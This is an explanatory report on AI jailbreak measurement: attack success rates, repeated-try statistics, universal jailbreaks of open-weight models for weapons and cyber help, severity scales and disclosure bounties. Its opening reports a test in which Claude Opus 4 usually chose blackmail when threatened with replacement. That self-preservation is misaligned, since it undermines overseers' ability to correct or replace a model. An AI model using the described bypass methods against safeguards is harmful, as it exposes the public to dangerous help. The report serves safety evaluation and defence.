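The story helpfully includes, in the line under its headline, the fact that the model had only two options, which many readers would need to know before anything else. But Shibu also wrote that 84% was "much higher" than the rate for earlier models, which goes beyond the card. In the follow-up study, the size of the gap depended on which earlier model was compared. When replacement was the only threat the models faced, Opus 4's rate was 86%, compared with 1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 63% for Claude Sonnet 3.6.

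Anthropic did not report the number of attempts. The release decision was missing from the news story but was in the card's one-paragraph abstract. The fifth question is harder to score, because Anthropic benefits from a reputation for candour about safety, but few companies would invent a result like this about a product they were launching that day.

The largest error is the opening sentence's prediction that the model "will likely resort to blackmail" if it detects a plan to take it offline. The test does not support this, because Opus 4 preferred to plead its case when it could. A more accurate headline would have been "New AI model usually chose blackmail in a test that left it one alternative".

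## What an attack success rate measures

Most reports about jailbreaks quote an attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or harmful requests on which the safeguards fail. One test can produce both shares, and they can differ. When the contractor attacked the biology safeguards of Larkfield, the invented company, the model answered 34 of 50 forbidden questions (68%). When Larkfield's staff repeated the same attack on the same model, it answered 27 (54%). Across both runs, 61 of 100 attempts succeeded. The share of questions that the model answered at least once is between 68% and 100%, depending on how many questions it answered both times.

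Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate, despite its name, normally measures how many of the attacker's goals were achieved. A common version counts a goal as achieved if any try at it worked, so testers can raise the rate by trying more often.

### How repeated tries raise the rate

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then k tries all fail with probability (1−p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^k. At p = 4.7%, the chance of at least one success is 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred.

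Claude Opus 4.5 had a one-try attack success rate of 4.7% on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so the rate does not measure how often users could jailbreak the model. Jailbreak success rates are calculated the same way.

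| Tries | Formula, with p = 4.7% | Measured for Opus 4.5 | Invented mix of easy and impossible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the success rate because it assumes every case is equally difficult. In practice, an attack on an easy case succeeds within the first few tries, after which more tries add nothing to the rate, while all hundred tries may fail on a hard case. The invented mix, in which each try has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%, reproduces the measured rates almost exactly.

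Other mixes would fit too, and the actual attempts may not have been independent. The match therefore does not show that 37% of the cases were safe, since attacks on some of them might have succeeded on the 200th attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that this spread in difficulty can matter more than the average. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, under 49 different settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate over 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's answers more random, because more requests then had a small chance of success rather than almost none.

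Published comparisons of attack success rates sometimes ignore how many tries each attack had. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries would succeed at least once on 98% of requests if it had 392 independent tries at each.

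An attacker may not need a jailbreak if repeating a harmful request is enough. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2 without disguising them. It answered none of them on the first try. When they repeated each request 100 times, the strictest of three automated judges flagged at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. A refusal on the first try is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing a user who keeps asking, at least for small models like this one.

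### The requests and the judge

The rate also depends on whether the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts labeled as forbidden, on which models were scored as failing 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. A high rate on such a set may mean only that the model answers reasonable questions.

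Testers also have to decide which answers count as harmful. With hundreds of thousands of answers to grade, they usually leave this to software. The crudest method looks for phrases typical of a refusal and counts every other answer as a success. By this method, one family of attacks in the study by Nguyen and colleagues succeeded 96.0% of the time, the highest rate of the eight families tested. When a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were, the same family came last, at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request.

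A stricter judge can still be wrong, and a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can distort a comparison between them. The measured success rate is the true success rate times the share of real successes the judge detects, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed on exactly half the requests for both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each.

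- On the first model, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so it reports a rate of 46%.
- On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%.

False alarms matter most when the true success rate is low. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate will be about 6%, and about five in six of the reported successes will be false alarms. Allowing more tries makes this worse, because each extra answer is another chance for a false alarm.

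### Two open-weight models under attack

An attack success rate can depend more on the attacker than on anything else. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% under a single reusable attack. Both figures are accurate, and a company or a journalist could quote either, but only the higher one reflects what happens when someone makes a modest effort to bypass the safeguards.

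FAR.AI had found much the same in May 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request but that attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in each field tested. None of the three attacks used required expertise in machine learning.

| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
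|---|---|---|
| Already public, written for the previous DeepSeek model | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Second attack | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Third attack | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The time the attacker needed is at least as informative as the success rate. It shows that a beginner could carry out the attack in an afternoon, and that DeepSeek had not blocked an attack that was already circulating. The model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack, so its answers probably had real substance.

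The cloud company Ubicloud gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. Its test used two automated attack methods that researchers published in 2023. The two results are compatible, since a model can resist old attacks and still fall to newer ones, but a buyer who saw only Ubicloud's score would have greatly underestimated the risk.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a broader comparison by Scale AI, which sells red-teaming. In September 2026, Scale sent six models the same 1,849 human-written prompts, covering eight kinds of cyberattack skill and 20 ways of persuading a model to help. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, 44%. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the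 best two models were below 1%, or fewer than 19 prompts each.

Scale's ranking is fairly trustworthy because the models faced the same prompts and the same judge, and judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 44% and 1%. However, Scale sent single messages from a fixed list, while FAR.AI looked for an attack that worked on its target, so Scale's 44% and FAR.AI's 99.4% don't show that Kimi is twice as unsafe as Scale's worst model. The fixed list also limits what the closed models' low rates show, since nobody adapted the prompts to get past their particular safeguards.

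### The bare model or the whole product

The rate also depends on which safeguards are running. When Anthropic tested its browser assistant with prompt injections, the attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards, and 1.4% with an improved set. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first safety classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

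The attack success rate also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports rates for Claude Opus 4.6 that range from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, injections failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

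The most relevant attack success rate is the one measured on the whole product if a company hosts the model, or on the bare model if it is open-weight.

### When every attack fails

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a large red-teaming effort had found no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the classifiers tested, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants could earn up to $35,000 for finding one technique that would get answers to eight such questions. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, nobody found a technique that worked on all eight. The best one took 30 hours to find and worked on six or seven.

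If those attempts had been random draws from everything an attacker might try, the result would be very reassuring. When k independent tries all fail, the formula for repeated tries gives 95% confidence that p is below roughly 3/k, which is about one in 66,000 for 198,000 tries.

But red-teamers try many small variations on one idea, and these tend to fail for the same reason, so their attempts are not a random sample of attacks. If the 198,000 attempts contained only 200 distinct ideas, then by the same rule up to 1.5% of new ideas could still work. Even this assumes that later attackers think like the participants, but they are free to look for whatever the participants missed. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, because a universal jailbreak keeps working until the developer blocks it.

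Anthropic's earlier tests show how little a failed search can rule out. The table gives the results for four successive versions of the classifiers.

| Version | Attempts | Techniques that worked on more than five of eight questions | Techniques that worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
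| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| January 2026 version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The bounty for the two-stage version involved almost three times as many attempts as the January bounty and also produced no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

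The apparent improvement from the two-stage version to the January one is also uncertain. At the earlier discovery rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two serious findings on average, and the testers found one.

The January result still suggests that people with similar skills, working for a similar time, would probably fail to find a universal jailbreak. It is much weaker evidence about how a team like AISI's would do, since that team got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards on single questions within hours.

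### What a release decision can take from a rate

Two attack success rates are comparable if the testers changed only what they wanted to compare and kept the requests, attacks, number of tries, judge and set-up the same. Gray Swan's benchmark comes close to this. On that benchmark, the rate was 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for GPT-5.1, according to VentureBeat. A table in the same article puts the 4.7% next to 89% for GPT-5, but different testers obtained the 89% using different attacks, before OpenAI had patched the model. VentureBeat acknowledges later in the article that such differences make direct comparison difficult.

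The industry consortium MLCommons has proposed a measure called the "Resilience Gap". Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define it as the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share under attack, with the same judge for both so that the comparison is fair. They suggest that companies set a maximum gap before release. By FAR.AI's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap would be as much as 99 percentage points. But the gap reflects only the attacks that testers include, and MLCommons uses publicly known ones.

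*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, measures cost instead of a success rate. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a technique that works on over three quarters of the requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field cost $58. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no such technique and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It warned that this was "not a certificate of safety" and that experts could find many more ways past the safeguards. A cost is easier to use in a release decision than a rate, because a company can compare it with what the attackers it worries about could afford.

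A high attack success rate is more conclusive than a low one. If an attack that takes few resources works on 99% of requests, the company cannot rely on the safeguard to stop anyone who knows the attack, regardless of other test results. The company hardly needs a precise rate to conclude this, since a single reproducible universal jailbreak would be enough. A low rate shows only that particular attackers mostly failed with the time and methods they had. Neither a high rate nor a low one shows how much harm the model's answers could do.

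Comparing attack success rates before and after a fix can also help check whether the fix worked, if the test is large enough. Larkfield's rate fell from 68% to 54% between two runs of the same attack with no fix in between, so a similar drop after a fix would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

For the same reasons, a company that wanted a numerical limit in its safety framework would have to specify much more than the number. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 4.5 would have met a 5% limit if the attacker had one try, but missed it by a wide margin if the attacker had ten.

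## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

An attack success rate measures how often safeguards fail, but a jailbreak that works every time may still give an attacker nothing new. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed grading jailbreaks by how much danger they add. It outlined four criteria on June 30, 2026, in the post announcing the model's return. A few days later, it published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

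Anthropic argued that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which findings to deal with first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary in a security newsletter, cites NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev's proof, published in June 2026, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If every model has some jailbreak, finding one isn't enough to decide a release, and somebody has to judge how serious it is.

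### How the scale works

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A reviewer assigns a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work, or speeds experts up a great deal | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same, or an expert has to sort the good output from the bad |
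| Breadth | The technique works on many targets, tasks or kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw, which scores zero |
| Ease of weaponization | One prompt is enough, or the first or second try succeeds | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

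Capability gain is about skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization is about skill at using language models. A technique that takes a week of careful prompting but then produces expert-quality exploits would score high for gain and low for ease.

The reviewer adds the four scores, and the total gives an initial level. Adding the scores suits a scale whose levels grow exponentially if each point multiplies the risk. If each point tripled the risk, a jailbreak with two points for capability gain, one for breadth and one for ease would carry 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the risk of a jailbreak at the bottom of every axis. The tripling is only an illustration, since Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" and doesn't specify a multiple.

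This reading also helps explain why capability gain has its own rule. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, it hardly matters how broad, easy or well known it is, so a zero for capability gain ends the scoring and the finding is CJS-0. A zero for discoverability adds nothing to the total but doesn't and shouldn't cancel the other scores, because a technique known to only one team can still do harm.

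The drawback is that a one-point difference in capability gain could move a jailbreak up more than one level. A well-known, easy technique that works on many tasks gets the lowest level if its gain is zero, but if it scores a single point for gain, its high scores on the other three axes count too. Developers and their critics are therefore likely to argue most about whether a gain is small or zero.

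The initial level is a floor. Reviewers may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- One particular output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model, so a fix will take a long time.
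- The jailbreak links up with other unresolved findings, and the combination is materially worse.

The floor prevents a company from accepting the scores and then citing special circumstances to play down an awkward result. But the company can still give low scores in the first place. The draft also leaves unclear whether a reviewer can raise a finding's severity after a zero for capability gain has ended the scoring.

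*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's worked examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 if it repeats what any tutorial contains.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

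Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library. It lets attackers run almost any code on a vulnerable system. About 10% of digital assets were vulnerable, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*

Anthropic imagined a jailbroken model discovering the flaw in December 2021, and assumed that no other tool or model could find it then. That jailbreak is severe because the capability gain is large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the level is CJS-0, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it, so attackers can find it without the model.

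Log4Shell itself is still dangerous. It has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard measure of how severe a software flaw is. Another measure, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In February 2024, more than two years after Log4Shell became public, its EPSS score was still about 98%, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*. A hospital with an unpatched server should act on those figures. The CJS level is instead meant for deciding how urgently an AI company should repair a safeguard.

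### Scoring the Amazon finding

In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5 and matched its exploit demonstration. On that evidence, the capability gain is zero, or close enough that a reviewer would probably call it zero, so the finding is CJS-0.

Scores on the other axes would matter only if the gain were higher. The table gives rough judgements based on the public accounts of Amazon's report.

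| Axis | Evidence | Rough score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models did the same | Zero |
| Breadth | Several flaws, but one kind of task | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | A plain request worked, but turning the output into scripts took several manual steps | Middle |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but the request was simple and the press soon described it | High |

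The finding would have received a higher level only if Fable 5 had found a flaw, or written an exploit, that other available tools could not. The other three scores would then have counted, so even a modest gain might have moved the finding well above CJS-0. Reviewers could have raised the level again if the flaw had been critical, previously unknown and in widely used software, no matter how narrow the technique was.

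Amazon's test was unlikely to produce such a result because the researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. The score of zero therefore covers only what they got from the model. Scoring everything the technique could do would require something like the experiment on unpatched code that Mowshowitz proposed.

A zero still seems right on Katie Moussouris's account, even though Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's level when there is no near-term fix. Moussouris, who reviewed the report, argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that the ability could not be removed "without making the model worse at fixing bugs". But if attackers gain nothing from the behaviour, leaving it in place does little harm. Anthropic also blocked the specific technique almost completely within three weeks.

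Anthropic drew up the scale just after fighting an order based on this finding, so a low score for the finding is not independent support for Anthropic's position. The scale still makes the disagreement easier to settle, because someone who thinks the finding was serious has to show that weaker models could not match it, and anyone with the report and access to those models can check.

### The rival axes from CNAS

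Four days before Anthropic's outline, CNAS proposed that the US government judge jailbreaks on four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

| What a reviewer wants to know | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks: how dangerous the content is, and whether it was otherwise out of reach |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cyber | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many across fields |
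| Does it last through a long task? | No separate axis | Depth: a single exchange, a conversation, or long work by an agent |
| How hard is it to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one sophisticated team to a prompt anyone can copy |

Depth is the most useful factor missing from Anthropic's list. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 at first worked only on single questions. Within days AISI extended it to multi-step tasks, though it was unreliable on long ones. CNAS's depth axis records that progress directly. Under CJS, a reviewer would have to reflect it in the scores for capability gain or ease of weaponization, and two reviewers might score it differently.

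CNAS's axes also cover biology and other fields, while the CJS scale covers only cyber. But CNAS assigns no points and gives no rule for combining its axes, so two people could agree on all four and still disagree about the overall severity. CNAS does link severity to a range of responses, from patching the jailbreak to verifying users' identities to cutting off public access. Anthropic has made a narrower promise to begin temporary countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

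### Lessons from CVSS

Anthropic cites CVSS as a model, but about two decades of use in software security have exposed its flaws. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS is a good common language but a poor guide to what to fix first, because the base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected system, or how much that system matters. The newsletter cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing them at random. It also says organisations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS-based strategies require.

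The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. It now uses SSVC, a decision framework that takes more of the circumstances into account.

The CJS scale avoids some of these problems. Discoverability and ease of weaponization at least partly indicate whether an attack is likely, and capability gain is measured relative to what attackers already have. But none of the four axes covers whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Reviewers could treat active use as a reason to raise the level, since Anthropic's list of reasons is not exhaustive.

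The scale also leaves out how the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's production systems on its own than in a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did with CVSS.

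### A baseline that keeps rising

If a jailbreak's severity is measured by the capability it adds beyond existing tools, its score falls as other models improve. That is reasonable for Log4Shell, but the falling score can hide a growing danger.

Suppose twelve new models come out in a year, and each one, once jailbroken, makes an attacker 5% more productive than the best tool available before it. None of the twelve jailbreaks would score high for capability gain, but together they would make the attacker about 80% more productive (1.05^12 ≈ 1.80). A developer's own older models also add to the baseline. For example, five of the eight models in Anthropic's exploit comparison were its own.

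Comparison with current tools is still the right way to decide what to repair first. A company that spends a month blocking help available from any other model protects almost nobody. But the score should not be used as evidence that the overall risk is low. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. However, a model that found Log4Shell would always look alarming against a fixed baseline. Developers could publish comparisons with both current tools and those of a fixed year, so that readers could see the immediate and accumulated gains.

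A jailbreak's score also depends on whether the baseline counts rival models with or without their safeguards. Anthropic's draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline, which could mean either. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that attackers could break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards failed almost every time in tests by Struppek and colleagues. If jailbroken rivals count, the developers with the weakest safeguards lower everyone else's scores. If they don't, a company may have to treat a jailbreak as serious even when an attacker could get the same help elsewhere for less than $300.

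Anthropic's case for a low score on the Amazon finding does not seem to depend on this choice, because Anthropic said the other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. The draft needs a rule for harder cases, which should at least exclude from the comparison whatever the same technique unlocks in other models. Otherwise, if one jailbreak worked on five companies' models, each company could point to the other four and report no capability gain.

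An earlier scoring system treats such a jailbreak in the opposite way. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, rates techniques from 0 to 10, and 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

A technique that works on every vendor and model tested gets four points for that alone. This makes sense for a flaw the whole industry shares, but the formula has no term for what attackers could already do without the jailbreak.

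To raise the weakest safeguards, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use. If every hosted model met it, jailbroken rival models would count for less in the baseline. Open-weight models would stay in the baseline permanently, since nobody can recall them.

### Self-grading, combined jailbreaks and biology

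Under the draft, a developer could grade the severity of attacks on its own product. Resilient Cyber compares this to the way some software vendors maintain their own scoring systems. Adam Gleave, who leads the outside testing group FAR.AI, reports that companies listen to his organisation but already "contest severity" and set their own dates for fixes (Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*).

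Published criteria help somewhat, because a critic can challenge a particular score, but they help much less if the company keeps the evidence private. The reporter would need to see the comparison behind the capability score, including which models the company tested and how hard it tried with each. CNAS would go further and have government agencies assess severity.

Small jailbreaks can also combine into a serious one. CAISI showed this with ChatGPT Agent by combining two seemingly useless software flaws with an attack on the AI itself. Scored separately, each flaw might have received a low level and a low priority. Anthropic's rule on linked findings allows for this, but only if the reviewer knows about the other findings and spots the connection. A company would therefore need to keep its low-scoring reports and rescore them when related ones arrive. The rule for zeros is awkward here,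 because a finding that adds nothing alone may supply the missing step in an attack.

The scale fits biology badly. Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly accelerate experts. In biology, help for people with little expertise is also a major worry, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for it. A jailbreak that crossed either threshold might get only a middling score because the scale was designed around expert hackers.

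Breadth also matters differently for cyberattacks and biological attacks. An attacker on computer networks benefits from a technique that works on many flaws, because defenders patch them one by one. Someone trying to cause an epidemic may need only one pathogen, though a broad technique would help with the many steps involved. Reviewers can also test an exploit by running it on a test machine, but they can't safely test instructions for a weapon, so they would have to rely on expert judgement or slow laboratory studies.

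These are reasons to write a separate biology scale while keeping the cyber one. Anthropic limited its proposal to cyber, but a biology scale could use the same general approach of weighing gain, reach and effort, with different definitions and weights.

### What has happened since July

Anthropic has begun to use severity terms in its own reports. It said that it found no "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of the CJS scale, so this statement would not rule out a jailbreak at CJS-3, one level down.

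On November 10, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four axes. Companies could use it as a common scale, but because it comes from an industry body, it does not commit any government to using it.

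Another candidate is AIVSS, a scoring system for AI flaws from the security organisation OWASP, which was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber published its commentary. It covers more than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals. Resilient Cyber thinks AIVSS would be the most natural place for a jailbreak scale, though the commentary's author is a founding member of the project. The founding members also include staff from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and people from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' control but not end it.

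## Reporting a jailbreak: today's channels and the proposed process

Outside researchers often have no good way to report a jailbreak to the company that made the model. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed a safety address at xAI about a universal jailbreak, because the company's bug bounty excludes problems with what its models say. His screenshots included redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, according to the essay he and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI published in AI Frontiers in August 2026.

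xAI may have read the email and fixed the flaw without telling him. But he could only find out by attacking the model again, and probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. He also had no agreed date after which he could warn anyone else.

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker whose Fable 5 claim Anthropic had disputed, said he was withholding a universal jailbreak for a disclosure period. A researcher who does this alone sets the deadline, and unless the developer comments, outsiders can't tell whether it has received the technique, accepted the date or fixed anything.

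### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software companies and security researchers fought over the same problem for years before they settled on coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company about a flaw privately, and they agree on an embargo, traditionally a few months, to give the company time to fix it. During the embargo, the researcher can still warn other affected parties in private. The researcher may publish once the embargo ends, so the company has a reason to fix the flaw before then.

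Reporting a flaw gets difficult when it affects many companies, since one person can hardly negotiate with all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such reports since 1988. It takes in reports, contacts the affected companies, helps arrange the embargo and publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

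The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has already handled jailbreaks this way. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on many products. One affected products from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the other affected products from seven of them. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but thought a weakness shared by so many products raised the risk.

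| Company | CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication on April 25, 2025 | Statement in the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Called it a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | April 8 | 17 | None |

The process brought the finding to seven companies and then to the public, but it was less successful at establishing whether anyone had fixed the problem. According to the advisory, various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, yet it lists the status of six of the seven as "unknown". It also lists DeepSeek as unaffected by the first technique in one place and affected in another. A customer could not have worked out from the advisory which products were still vulnerable.

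One of the reported techniques may still have worked more than a year and a half after the advisory. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reports a complaint from a researcher who worked with CERT staff and found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". He says that he tried one of them, called Inception, again shortly before the company's stock-market flotation, and that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. He also says that Anthropic did not answer his reports.

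The first jailbreak in CERT/CC's advisory is also called Inception, so the two accounts probably concern the same technique. The recent claim comes second-hand from one researcher. Claude models have also changed several times since 2025, so a later model may have become vulnerable again after a real fix. In either case, a company's "resolved" label is weak evidence unless someone outside the company re-tests both the fix and later models.

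### What the companies accept

Most of the large developers' own channels are narrower than CERT/CC's. The table shows the main routes for reporting a jailbreak, mostly as of summer 2026.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Payment | Secrecy | Telling rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private biology bounty | Universal ones, for biology | $50,000, less for partial success | Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Unclear |
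| OpenAI's public safety bounty | None, with possible case-by-case exceptions | For other kinds of flaw | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's private weapons bounty | Universal ones, mainly for biology | Up to $35,000 in the round reported in January 2026 | NDA, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic's open cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No NDA, but the timing of publication is agreed with Anthropic | Allowed |
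| Anthropic's email address | Any | None stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google | None in its bounty, only through feedback tools in its products | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | None | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | None in its bounty, only through a safety email address | None | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's biology bounty pays the most. OpenAI (2026) made it permanent in July and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them. In the version for GPT-5.5, participants had to find one prompt that would make the model answer all five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Only the first to succeed would receive the full reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

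OpenAI's public safety bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), mainly covers agents that cause harm or that an attacker can hijack. A hijacking must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This excludes an attack that works one time in three, even though an attacker who could repeat it would soon succeed. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix. A researcher could submit a serious cyber jailbreak on that basis, but wouldn't know in advance whether OpenAI would accept it.

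Anthropic has both the most restrictive terms and the most open ones. Participants in its weapons bounty may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. Its cyber programme, launched on the bounty platform HackerOne when Fable 5 returned in July, lets anyone submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

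Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak and Anthropic needed to show that it could handle the next one. That is plausible, but there is also a safety reason to treat the subjects differently. Publishing a cyber technique can help defenders find and repair flaws, while publishing a way to get weapons instructions helps almost no one with good intentions. But that only justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret. It doesn't explain why researchers shouldn't disclose that a jailbreak existed and how many weeks Anthropic took to fix it.

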